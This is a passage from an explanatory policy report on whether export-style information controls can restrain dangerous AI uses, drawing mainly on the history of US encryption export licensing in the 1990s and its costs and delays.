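# Can controls on information outputs restrain dangerous uses of AI models?

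## What information controls are and how to judge them

An information control is a rule that limits who may publish, send, receive or generate a piece of information. Governments have long used such rules to guard military secrets. Information controls differ from rules on physical objects, such as gun permits, and from rules on harmful acts, such as laws against breaking into someone else's computer. They became harder to apply once machines could act on information directly. A computer runs a program, a 3D printer turns a file into a part, and an AI model writes working instructions for anyone who asks.

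When a file, a model or a research finding can help someone do harm, the state can punish the harm afterwards, restrict the materials, or try to limit the information itself. Limiting the information is appealing because it is the earliest intervention, before anyone suffers. But many people who mean no harm usually use the same file, and in the United States a limit on information soon raises questions about the constitutional protection of speech. A policymaker therefore has to find out whether the law allows the control and whether it would stop enough people to be worth the trouble.

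### Five things a rule can reach

"Information" is too loose a word for this purpose. Five different things have become targets of control, and each gives its holder something different.

A *design file* is a digital file that describes an object in enough detail for a machine such as a 3D printer to make it, directly or after conversion. Making the object also takes the machine, the material and some skill.

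*Source code* is a program as people write and read it, and *object code* is the form a computer executes. Programmers can study and adapt source code, but object code is nearly unreadable. Engineers can work backwards from object code to source code, though Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the process as challenging and inefficient.

*Model weights* are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Anyone with the weights, the model's architecture (the plan of how the numbers fit together), and enough computing power can run a copy. Some developers release an *open-weight model*, whose weights anyone can download. Others offer a *hosted model*, which stays on the provider's servers and answers requests sent over the internet.

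An *output* is the text, code or other content that a model returns to a user. Users of a hosted model receive its outputs but not its weights. The model produces an output only when someone requests it, so a control on outputs has to work at the time of the request.

*Know-how* is the hardest of the five to define. It covers the methods, findings and skills needed to build a capability, whether in papers, internal documents or people's heads. Export officials have struggled with it for decades. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which supplier countries coordinate their export controls, divides "technology" into technical data, such as blueprints and formulae, and technical assistance, which is help from someone with the know-how. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, thinks technical data could conceivably include AI algorithms, training data and trained models.

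Writers on AI security make similar distinctions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) names weights and research ideas as the main sensitive information in AI. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists separate measures for securing weights, protecting algorithmic secrets, limiting which users have access, and restricting open release. A hosted model can give a paying customer a harmful answer even if its weights are secure, and filtering its answers does not affect a copy running on someone's own computers. A rival can also acquire some of a hosted model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation.

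### How American export law handles information

Most American attempts to control such information have used export law, which has two sets of rules. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover arms. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover dual-use items, those with both civilian and military uses. The EAR do not cover anything the State Department controls exclusively.

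Each regime has a control list of things that may need permission for export. ITAR's is the US Munitions List, which covers technical data as well as weapons. *§ 120.33 Technical data*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines the term to include blueprints, plans and instructions required to design, make, operate or repair a defence article, along with software directly related to one. The definition excludes general scientific and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities. An exporter unsure whether an item is on the list may ask the State Department for a ruling.

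An *export licence* is government permission required before a listed item or listed information goes to a foreign country or person. The State Department has wide discretion over the licences it issues. Under eCFR's *General Policies and Processes*, it may refuse a licence whenever it believes refusal would further world peace, national security or foreign policy, and the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people usually use to challenge federal agencies in court, does not cover these decisions.

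The Commerce Control List gives each entry a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). BIS's *Classify your item* explains that the first digit identifies the broad category, the letter identifies the product group and the last three digits identify the specific entry. Encryption software, for instance, is 5D002. Items that the Commerce rules cover but the list does not describe are labelled EAR99, and their exporters usually need no licence. An item can therefore be covered by the rules without needing a licence. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the item, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

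Catch-all controls fill some of the gaps in the control lists by covering unlisted software and technology bound for uses such as nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. But the lists were developed around products, and they fit general-purpose information badly. Technology controls apply only to information "required" for a controlled item to reach its controlled performance level. Brockmann concludes that basic machine-learning algorithms would usually fail that test, even where the finished model passed it, because the algorithms have so many other uses.

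Information can also count as exported without crossing a border. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a *deemed export* to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Object code is exempt. A release can be a conversation or an inspection that reveals the technology. The arms rules are stricter about nationality. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, they treat the release as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now has permanent residency. If a French engineer who was formerly an Iranian citizen works in Boston on a temporary visa, showing that engineer a controlled drawing is an export to France under the BIS rules, and to both France and Iran under the arms rules.

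The Commerce rules deliberately leave out a large category of information. Under the *published exclusion*, in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, they do not cover unclassified technology or software once it is available to the public with no restriction on passing it further. Making it available through a library, an open conference or a public website qualifies, as does sending a manuscript to a journal with the intention of publishing it. The arms rules have a similar exclusion for information in the "public domain", which Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* compares with the Commerce version. Under these exclusions, a researcher may need a licence to email a controlled method to one colleague abroad but not to post the same method publicly.

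Two kinds of published material remain under the Commerce rules as exceptions. The first is some encryption software, which is still controlled as a result of the licensing fights of the 1990s. A printed book of encryption source code is outside the rules, but the same code on a disk can be covered. The second is files posted online that are ready for a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to produce a firearm, or its frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism. In both cases, regulators chose to control a form that a machine can use directly.

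Adding entries to a control list takes time, so the Commerce Department can act faster by sending an *is-informed letter*, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a stated transaction. According to guidance from BIS (2024), each letter sets out the items or activities it covers, the policy for reviewing applications and the way to apply. A company that ignores the letter faces the same administrative or criminal penalties as for any other breach. A letter can require a licence where none was needed before. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) reported that BIS sent such letters to chip companies ahead of its October 2022 rule on exports to China, and that a lawyer at a defence conference complained that the items in these letters appear on no control list. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one to require a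 licence before any foreign person could receive two models from the AI company Anthropic, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

### Where free-speech law comes in

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from government restriction, and courts have had to decide how far that protection extends to code. Three ideas come up repeatedly in this body of law.

*Prior restraint* is a government order or licence requirement that stops speech before publication, rather than punishing it afterwards. American hostility to it goes back to the English system of licensing printers, which lapsed in 1695. Under that system, according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Freedom of Expression in the United States*, nobody could publish without prior approval from state or church. In the best-known modern case, *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the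 government tried and failed to stop two newspapers from publishing a classified study of the Vietnam War. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated that any such restraint carries a "heavy presumption against its constitutional validity". An export licence for information uncomfortably resembles the old printer's licence, since the speaker must ask permission first.

*Strict scrutiny* is the test courts apply to laws that target speech because of its content. Courts presume such laws unconstitutional and uphold few of them. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it.

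*Intermediate scrutiny* is the milder test for laws that burden speech for reasons unrelated to its content. The law must advance an important interest and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) shows how much the choice of test matters. Congress had in effect banned the video app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and accepted that the government's worry about China collecting Americans' data was unrelated to the videos' content. It applied the milder test, deferred substantially to the government's national security judgement, and upheld the law. Officials defending an information control will therefore want to argue that their concern is what a file does, regardless of what it expresses.

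### Four questions about whether a control works

A lawful control can still be useless. Four questions go a long way towards telling a useful control from a useless one:

1. Is the information the scarce ingredient?
2. How few people hold it?
3. Can anyone prevent copies, or recall them?
4. Is there a substitute beyond the rule's reach?

The test of scarcity is *uplift*, which is how much a source of information raises a person's chance of causing harm compared with their chance without it. If the main obstacle is a rare material or years of laboratory practice, the information provides little uplift, so withholding it does little to prevent harm.

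Whether enforcement is practical depends on how many people hold the information. Officials can deal with three companies but not with three hundred thousand hobbyists. They may not even notice a breach, since sending a file leaves far less for customs to see than shipping a crate. Brockmann points out that some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters. At first, few people hold the weights of the most capable models, because few can afford the vast computing resources needed to train them. However, *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that some insiders might release weights because they believe in unrestricted access to technology. Having few holders would not prevent such a release.

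On copying, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that export controls work reasonably well for physical hardware, because officials can trace the object, and less well for software. It considers downloadable weights closer to encryption than to centrifuges, and it treats the encryption controls of the 1990s as a failure. That judgment is based only on the final outcome, and a control that eventually fails may still have achieved something before then. It is harder to dispute that public weights cannot be recalled, and *Superintelligence Strategy* calls them "irreversibly proliferated". The provider of a hosted model is better placed because it can cut off a user's access, though it cannot take back answers it has already given.

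American rules reach far, but they may not cover every substitute. The Commerce rules apply to US-origin items anywhere in the world, and to some foreign goods with enough American content or made with American technology. A model trained abroad by a foreign company may fall outside them entirely. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restrictions on their own push demand towards less transparent suppliers. If so, a control can leave officials knowing less than before.

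An invented example shows how the answers combine. Suppose 1,000 people are seeking some dangerous capability and the government restricts the information they want. Of these, 700 can get the information elsewhere, so the control does not touch them. Of the other 300, 40% lack the materials or the skill and would have failed anyway. That leaves 180 people for whom the information is the thing that matters. If the control stops 90% of those, it stops 162 people, or 16.2% of all the seekers. As a formula:

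share stopped = (1 − *s*) × (1 − *m*) × *c*

Here *s* is the share of people who have a substitute, *m* is the share of the rest who lack materials or skill, and *c* is the share of the remaining people whom the control stops. The number of holders and the ease of copying affect *c*. With the figures above, the result is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.162.

If the substitute share rises from 70% to 95% and nothing else changes, only 50 people depend on the controlled source. Of these, 20 would have failed anyway, and the control stops 27 of the remaining 30. That is 2.7% of all seekers, a sixth of the earlier figure, even though enforcement is just as good. Perfect enforcement would raise it only to 3%, so a government in that position gains almost nothing from stricter enforcement.

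The percentage also depends on whom one counts. If 40% of all 1,000 seekers lack materials or skill, then only 600 could have succeeded, and the control stops 27% of those in the first case and 4.5% in the second. Seekers also differ in how dangerous they are. Those with no substitute are probably less resourceful, so a control may stop amateurs but not a foreign intelligence service. Such a control can still be worth having. *Superintelligence Strategy* considers it implausible to secure weights against the most capable states and aims instead to stop terrorists and rogue insiders, on the view that non-state actors are far more likely to build biological weapons. The formula also omits the harm to people who wanted the information for legitimate reasons.

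It also leaves out time. Suppose the controlled information leaks after a year, so the control delays the 162 people but stops none of them. If defenders do nothing during that year, the same harm happens later. If they fix two-thirds of the vulnerable systems, only a third of the targets remain, both for the 162 and for anyone with a substitute who has not yet attacked. A delay that defenders use in this way counts as success. Anthropic seems to have had something like this in mind with Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*, in the newsletter keepingpacenews, reports that the company at first gave the model only to a small group of vetted organisations, under a programme named Project Glasswing. The value of such a head start depends on how many flaws those organisations fix before others gain the same ability. A head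 start is worth less where defenders have nothing to fix, as with a gun file, which police cannot patch against.

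## How the United States licensed the export of encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. For most of the 1990s, the United States regulated exports of encryption software as if it were a weapon. The US Munitions List included cryptographic software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality", and anyone sending such software abroad needed the State Department's permission.

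The United States controlled the export of encryption to protect its ability to eavesdrop. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress ordered, the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption, which makes intercepted messages unreadable. They were also meant to let the government see what companies were building, since a firm had to show its encryption to officials before selling it abroad. Senior intelligence officials already accepted that they would lose much of their access in the long run, so they hoped at most for delay. Export law was also the tool they had left, according to Diffie and Landau's *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000), because the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had tried and failed in the 1970s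 to gain legal control over academic research on encryption. Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau worked for the computer maker Sun Microsystems and thought the controls absurd, so their history presents one side of the dispute.

### From request to licence

An exporter first had to ask the State Department whether the product fell on the Munitions List or the Commerce list, a procedure called *commodity jurisdiction*. The Department consulted the NSA before ruling.

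If a product went to Commerce, the government reviewed it once, and the company could usually sell it abroad after that. If it stayed on the Munitions List, the company generally needed a separate licence for every sale, with the customer named, although from 1983 the State Department also approved some arrangements that covered many buyers. Diffie and Landau point out that many manufacturers sold through resellers and did not know who their final customers were. Licences also took weeks or months, often longer than a business would wait for even a major system. Commerce had to decide within 120 days and consider whether foreigners could buy something equivalent elsewhere, while the State Department had no deadline and could ignore foreign supply.

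For ordinary software, the ruling depended mostly on the strength of the encryption. In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of cryptographic software, that mass-market products could move to the Commerce list if they used RSA's RC2 or RC4 cipher with a key no longer than 40 bits. Products had to prevent users from altering the encryption, and those containing both ciphers could not run the same data through both, because the combination might have been stronger than either cipher alone.

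The State Department used what it called a vector test to check compliance. It sent the company test data and a random key, and the company encrypted the data with its product and returned the result. If the result was correct, the product qualified automatically. Usually only the object code moved to the Commerce list, while the source code, which a buyer could modify, stayed a munition. The National Research Council noted that these conditions appeared in a State Department newsletter and not in the official register of rules, so officials could change them without asking for public comment.

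The government did allow some exports of strong encryption. Banks could use keys of any length for money transfers, because officials thought the world's financial system was worth protecting. The Commerce Department automatically handled products that only checked a user's identity or detected tampering. American companies could usually get licences for strong encryption in their own foreign offices, but this practice was unwritten, and vendors could not be sure which customers qualified. The State Department and the NSA also claimed control over products that contained no encryption but had a "socket" where a customer could plug some in, although the regulations did not mention sockets. Companies disliked this but generally went along with it.

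### What each bit of a key is worth

A key is a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1, so a key of *k* bits has 2ᵏ possible values. If a cipher has no flaw that offers a shortcut, an attacker has to try the keys one after another, a method known as *brute force*. On average the right key turns up halfway through:

average search time = 2ᵏ⁻¹ ÷ *r*

Here *r* is the number of keys the attacker can test per second. Each additional bit in the key doubles the search time, whatever machine the attacker owns. A 56-bit key has 16 more bits than a 40-bit key, so it takes 65,536 times as long to search.

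*Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, January 1996) calculated the cost of finding a 40-bit key. A commercially available programmable chip that cost $200 could test 30 million keys a second. Mounted on a card for about $400, it would find a 40-bit key in an average of 2³⁹ ÷ 30,000,000 ≈ 18,300 seconds, or about five hours. The paper did the same calculation for attackers with more money and for 56-bit keys, the length used by the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's cipher for sensitive unclassified data since 1977.

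| Key length | Possible keys | $10,000 of off-the-shelf chips | $300,000 of off-the-shelf chips | $10 million of custom chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 minutes | 24 seconds | 0.005 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 18 months | 19 days | 6 minutes |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 7 × 10²¹ years | 2 × 10²⁰ years | 5 × 10¹⁶ years |

The times for 40 and 56 bits come from Blaze and colleagues. The 128-bit times are the 56-bit ones multiplied by 2⁷², and even the shortest is millions of times the age of the universe. IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996) reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, hired the cryptographers, so the software industry had an interest in these estimates. But the arithmetic is easy to check, and by then people had broken 40-bit keys in practice. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez,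 at the French research institute INRIA, recovered one in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. The following January an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also took eight days, using a single $83,000 machine.

Encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key, so customers had no technical reason to accept the weaker version. Blaze and colleagues advised using keys of at least 75 bits for data that needed protection at the time. For new systems they advised 90 bits, assuming that computing power for a given price would keep doubling every 18 months and that some secrets had to last 20 years.

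The National Research Council found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and suspected a political compromise. Many outside observers assumed that the NSA would approve only products it could easily break, so they took approval as proof that a product was inadequate. The Council replied that, by this reasoning, government and industry could never agree on any level of strength. Diffie and Landau point out that the government gave something up by allowing even 40-bit keys. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. If even a few per cent of the world's traffic had used 40-bit keys, the agencies could not have sorted it at that speed, even though they could have broken any single message they chose.

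Officials were in effect grading ciphers by strength, with weak ones for civilians and strong ones for armies. Diffie and Landau object that encryption good enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough to protect a military secret, which seems to me the decisive objection to any line between civilian and military encryption.

### A book and a disk

Philip Karn, a software engineer, tested how the rule applied to the same code in print and on disk. In February 1994 he requested a ruling on *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that includes source code for several ciphers. Eighteen days later the State Department replied that the book was outside its jurisdiction, but that this ruling did not cover the disks available from the author. A week later, Karn submitted a disk containing the code printed in the book. The Department ruled that the disk was a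 defence article, on the same list as tanks and body armour. Karn appealed twice within the Department and lost the second appeal in June 1995, 15 months after he submitted the disk.

Karn's best argument was that the code was already public, and the arms rules excluded information in the public domain. Martha Harris, the official who decided his first appeal, answered in a letter from the U.S. State Department (1994) that the exclusion covered only technical data, which under the regulations did not include cryptographic software. Publishing the code therefore did not exempt it. Harris also judged the code strategically important enough to keep under licence.

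Karn then sued, and in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Judge Charles Richey (1996) ruled against him. Congress had barred courts from reviewing what belongs on the Munitions List, so Karn could not challenge the code's listing as arbitrary. Richey assumed that the First Amendment protected the source code, but he applied a form of intermediate scrutiny because he found that the government was concerned with what the code could do, not with any idea it expressed. William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director, had given the government's reason in a sworn statement: the spread of encryption would help foreign intelligence targets hide information vital to national security. Karn replied that foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey declined to weigh that argument because he considered it a foreign policy judgement for the President. An appeals court sent the case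 back in 1997, after the rules had changed, without overturning his decision.

Richey justified treating the book and the disk differently by citing Karn's concession that using the printed code took more time and effort. That is a real difference for one person with one book. But a foreign intelligence service could certainly pay someone to type the code, and once anyone has typed or scanned it, everyone else can copy the file.

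### PGP and the scanners

Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email, without asking for a ruling. In 1991 the Senate was considering a bill with a non-binding resolution that, had it become binding, would have forced makers of secure communications equipment to build in "trap doors" for the government. Zimmermann explained in a sworn declaration that he wrote and released PGP because he wanted Americans to have cryptography before it became illegal to use. He gave it away so that it would spread widely. PGP used keys far longer than the export rules allowed.

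*PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (Zimmermann, 2001) describes how PGP spread. On 5 June 1991, Zimmermann sent the program to two friends. One posted it to Peacenet, a network that political activists used worldwide. The other posted it to a public newsgroup on Usenet, an early internet discussion system, and marked it "US only" at Zimmermann's request. The label could not stop anyone from downloading the program, which was soon in use around the world.

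Federal prosecutors in San Jose investigated Zimmermann for three years. Charles Arthur of *The Independent* put the maximum sentence for unlicensed export at 51 months in prison. The prosecutors dropped the case on 11 January 1996, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped* reported that they gave no reason and that one of them stressed the law had not changed.

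Diffie and Landau suspect that a book contributed to the decision not to prosecute Zimmermann. In March 1995 MIT Press published the complete source code of PGP as a $55 volume, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. The publisher had asked the State Department for a ruling in January. Later that year Hortmann (1995), a mathematician at the University of Bremen, observed in *new source of PGP sourcecode* that the Department had not granted one and that international book distributors seemed to be taking no notice. He was already rebuilding the program by scanning the pages. To prosecute Zimmermann after that, the government would have had to explain why a file was a munition while shops abroad sold the same code on paper. Prosecutors never confirmed that the book influenced their decision.

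Activists did the same thing on a larger scale in 1997. *Publish and be scanned*, in The Irish Times, reports that PGP's fifth version filled 12 printed volumes and 6,000 pages, which volunteers took to Norway and scanned. *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (Antonomasia, 1997) adds that about 80 people proofread the scans before the program would compile. The volunteers did this largely to have a copy that had clearly been exported legally, since someone had already put the American version on a server in the Netherlands, although MIT's download page tried to block foreign users.

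Licensing could restrain software companies, because the government knew who they were and they had foreign sales to lose. It did little to restrain people who gave their work away, and investigating them may have backfired. Phil Zimmermann, who created the free encryption program PGP, later wrote that the investigation made it more popular.

### Spare keys for the government

By then the government was trying another approach. If it could not keep strong encryption from spreading, it might accept it as long as officials could still read the messages. This would preserve wiretaps while protecting users from everyone else.

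In early 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper system, which used an 80-bit cipher and was designed to let officials decrypt messages. Federal agencies would hold each key in parts, which officials could reassemble to read the messages, an arrangement called *key escrow*. For an attacker without those parts, a brute-force search would take 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as long as a search for a DES key. The government adopted Clipper as a federal standard, but Diffie and Landau report that it attracted few buyers. Foreign customers, in particular, had little reason to buy a product whose keys were held by US agencies.

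Officials then used export permission to bargain for access to encrypted data. In 1995 they offered to move 64-bit software to the Commerce list if it came with escrowed keys. They made a larger offer in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List*, a rule issued on 30 December 1996 by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS). By then the term was *key recovery* because, Diffie and Landau remark, "key escrow" had acquired a bad name. A recoverable product let officials with legal authority read a user's data without the user's cooperation or knowledge.

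Until the end of 1998, a company could export 56-bit encryption products without key recovery if it promised to help make key recovery the norm and filed a business plan for developing or marketing products that had it. The Bureau renewed this permission every six months if the company met the milestones in its plan. Companies could export products that already had key recovery to all but seven countries after a single review, as long as the Bureau approved whoever would hold the keys.

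The same rule moved all encryption except specifically military designs from the State Department to Commerce. Exporters had wanted this transfer, but much of the old regime came with it. President Clinton determined that exports of encryption could do harm even where foreigners sold comparable products, and so removed the requirement to consider foreign supply. The exclusion for published material did not apply to the transferred software. The rule still treated code printed in a book differently from code on a disk, though officials reserved the right to restrict print that a scanner could read. The Justice Department gained a role in reviewing licences. According to Diffie and Landau, the State Department staff who had handled encryption also moved to Commerce.

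Clinton justified the rule by citing international criminals as well as foreign policy and national security. Diffie and Landau see this as part of a shift in the government's public argument. Most American interception targeted other countries, many of them friendly, which was awkward to defend in public, so officials talked about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles. As a result, proposals came to serve police who had court orders more than agencies that wanted to collect traffic in bulk, and the intelligence agencies lost some of their enthusiasm for the proposals.

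The police had a real concern, since a well-encrypted phone call makes a lawful wiretap useless. But the industry had a case too. Diffie and Landau report that the typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and security-conscious foreign buyers could take their business elsewhere. Civil-liberties groups objected to the licence itself, which they saw as a return to the old licensing of printers. In a brief supporting Karn's appeal, the privacy group EPIC stressed that a person who published a listed item without permission risked seizure of the item and criminal liability.

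The National Research Council had already mostly sided with the critics. Opponents of the controls had expected little from its panel of 16, since many members were former officials, thirteen had security clearances, and the chair, Kenneth Dam, had been a senior State Department figure under President Reagan. But the panel concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. It recommended making 56-bit DES products easy to export and raising that threshold as technology improved, and it advised against any immediate, aggressive promotion of key escrow, as Tech Monitor reported. The panel's conclusions are stronger evidence than the software industry's complaints, because the panel had access to the government's side of the argument and had no product to sell.

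Key recovery lasted less than the two years the government had allowed for it. In September 1998 officials relaxed the rules for 56-bit products generally. Diffie and Landau write that by then users around the world had come to expect 128-bit keys.

### The rule of January 2000

Congress forced the next change to the controls without passing a law. Members had been introducing bills to loosen the controls since 1996, and in 1999 one of these bills, the Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) bill, passed all five House committees with jurisdiction. On 16 September, as the bill headed to the full House, the administration announced that it would rewrite the regulations to similar effect. Acting by regulation let the administration keep control of the rules and change them again later. Diffie and Landau also note that Vice President Al Gore was running for president and needed Silicon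 Valley's support.

Other pressures on the controls had built up. The armed forces wanted to buy ordinary commercial software, which would lack strong encryption as long as manufacturers were designing for export. Programmers around the world were writing open-source software together, so there was often no single company to license. The controls were also at risk in court. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) recounts how appeals courts in *Bernstein* and *Junger* treated encryption source code as protected speech, though the *Bernstein* court withdrew its opinion and *Junger* was decided only after the new rule.

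Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect on 14 January, companies could send encryption of any key length to private customers almost anywhere after one technical review. They could ship if the Bureau raised no objection within 30 days. Products it classed as "retail", meaning roughly those that sold widely and needed little support from the supplier, could go to foreign governments as well. Publicly available source code needed no review if its author charged no fee for commercial use. The author had only to email the Bureau a copy or the web address by the time of export, which is probably all Karn would have had to do to export his disk. Posting the code where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly sending it to a forbidden country.

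The government gave up most of the delay it had been seeking, but it could still learn a good deal about the industry's products and sales. Companies still had to submit most new products for review and report some sales. They also needed a licence to sell non-retail products to foreign governments, and the bans on exports to seven countries stayed in place. Equipment for protecting large communications networks did not count as retail, and Diffie and Landau point out that national communications systems are the main target of American eavesdropping. They call the result a clever compromise, though they think even the email requirement might be an unconstitutional prior restraint, and a pointless one, since the intelligence agencies presumably watched the web anyway.

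In October 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* loosened the rules further for allies. Exporters to the European Union and eight other countries no longer had to wait 30 days or distinguish between government and private buyers. Some paperwork remained elsewhere, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2002) was still updating its notification, review and reporting requirements, including those for some publicly available encryption source code.

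## What the encryption controls delayed and what they cost

When the United States loosened its encryption rules in 2000, companies in dozens of other countries were already selling encryption products. Opponents of the controls took this as proof of failure, since anyone abroad could buy strong encryption elsewhere. But intelligence officials had hoped only for delay. Judging the controls by that aim means asking whom they delayed and for how long, then weighing that delay against the harm the controls did.

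### Counting foreign products

The best-known count of foreign products is in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), by researchers at George Washington University and the security software company Network Associates. It lists 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, with the most from Britain (139) and Germany (104). At least 167 of the products, about a fifth, offered ciphers that the team classed as strong, such as Triple DES and the Swiss cipher IDEA, whose keys are at least twice as long as the 56-bit keys of DES.

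The list began in 1993 as a running survey and included 656 foreign products by December 1997. In 1999 the team spent three weeks updating it by posting a call for information to newsgroups and mailing lists, checking trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searching the web. They expected to find many more products with more time, so the new total of 805 is a minimum. At least some of the increase of 149 products in 17 months may reflect better searching rather than new products. Mexico's total, for example, rose from one to six because the team came across a company that had been in business since 1996.

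Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products comparable in quality on average. Network Associates had bought or downloaded a number of the foreign products, but Hoffman's team described no testing procedure. They also didn't measure how many people used each product, so their list counts a program with ten customers the same as one from Check Point, an Israeli firewall maker with more than 30,000. The list shows that substitutes existed, but not what share of people would have switched to them. Americans for Computer Privacy, which lobbied for looser controls, paid for part of the work.

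The Commerce Department and the NSA published their own study in January 1996. According to Hoffman and colleagues, the agencies concluded that American software still dominated world markets, and that some foreign products advertised as having strong ciphers might be less secure than claimed, which customers had no way to check. The NSA had an interest in that conclusion. But the agencies also conceded that export controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software, which is close to an admission that the controls were holding back encryption.

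Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar repeated the 1999 survey in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016) and found 865 products, 546 of them foreign. Few products from the 1999 list were still around. Schneier and his colleagues attributed the drop in the foreign total to the internet, which lets people download a product from anywhere. They judged quality from marketing material and called their totals a lower bound.

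Schneier and his co-authors wrote that the 1999 survey showed export restrictions "did nothing to reduce" the availability of encryption around the world. A count of products cannot show this, because nobody knows how many there would have been, or how many people would have used them, if American companies had been free to export. The controls may even have increased the number of foreign products by giving foreign companies a market.

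That seems to have happened with Brokat, a German company founded in 1994. A committee advising the Commerce Department reported in 1998 that Brokat had won half of the European internet banking market, starting by offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so American companies were losing sales of other banking software too. Foreign rivals also advertised their freedom from American rules. The Estonian company Cybernetica promised customers that its products had no "political" restrictions on key length. American companies responded by moving some of the work abroad. Hoffman and colleagues name PGP, RSA and Sun among those that bought foreign expertise and kept it overseas.

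### Who had to wait

Brokat's success is also evidence that the controls worked. Brokat could sell banks a way to strengthen weak browsers only because most browsers abroad were weak. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, had a similar product that sent traffic from 40-bit export browsers through its own 128-bit software. Banks would pay for such products, but people writing an email or buying a book usually would not.

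Ordinary users abroad could have found strong encryption if they had looked. The cryptographer Matthew Green recalls in *Attack of the week* (2015) that foreigners could easily get round the internet address checks meant to stop them downloading the strong version of Netscape's browser. But they had to know and care that their own version was weak. The controls therefore affected people who used whatever came with the computer much more than they affected a careful criminal or a foreign army.

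The export controls also weakened encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted its use. Diffie and Landau explain that security works badly when a company adds it to a finished product, and that making two versions was expensive, especially when both had to work together. Foreign customers would also have known that they were getting the weaker version. Many companies therefore built one product that they could export. Diffie and Landau conclude that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. This is a significant concession from opponents of the controls, although it rests on judgement rather than measurement. Control was much easier for most of those forty years because civilian demand was small and only a few companies made encryption equipment.

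Licensing kept strong encryption out of most foreign browsers for about five years. Netscape introduced SSL, the system that encrypted web connections, in about 1995, and the rules changed in January 2000. The delay was longer for people who kept using old versions.

Encryption by default came much later. Google made encrypted connections the default for Gmail in 2010, Apple began encrypting most data on iPhones under the owner's passcode in 2014, and WhatsApp finished encrypting all its users' messages end to end in 2016. Export licences cannot directly explain most of the delay, because by then companies had been free to sell strong encryption to private customers for a decade or more.

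Diffie and Landau also blame the difficulty of building encryption into communication systems and the need to spend heavily at the start on something of little use until nearly everyone has it. American customers did not want security enough to pay for a separate version. The National Research Council likewise warned in 1996 that products take time to fit into existing infrastructure and that a slow market gives vendors little reason to hurry. *Cryptography and Liberty 1999*, a report by the civil-liberties coalition GILC, called export controls the most powerful obstacle to encryption. That may have been true of international sales at the time, but it was probably not true of everyday use after 2000.

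The delay also depended on other governments. The Commerce Department and the NSA had found that every country that was a major producer of commercial encryption controlled its export to some extent. In 1998 American negotiators persuaded the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to exempt mass-market products from controls only up to 64 bits, which implied controls on anything stronger. Then a report for the European Parliament described Echelon, a network that the United States and Britain ran to intercept commercial satellite traffic and other communications. Many Europeans concluded that its purpose was commercial spying. By Diffie and Landau's account, European governments that had disagreed about encryption now agreed that they needed protection from American eavesdropping, which the export controls had helped to protect. In June 2000 the European Union announced the end of export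 controls among its members and close trading partners.

### How weak keys outlived the rules

Companies often left the weak encryption in their software after they no longer needed it. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could use it against people whose own software supported strong encryption.

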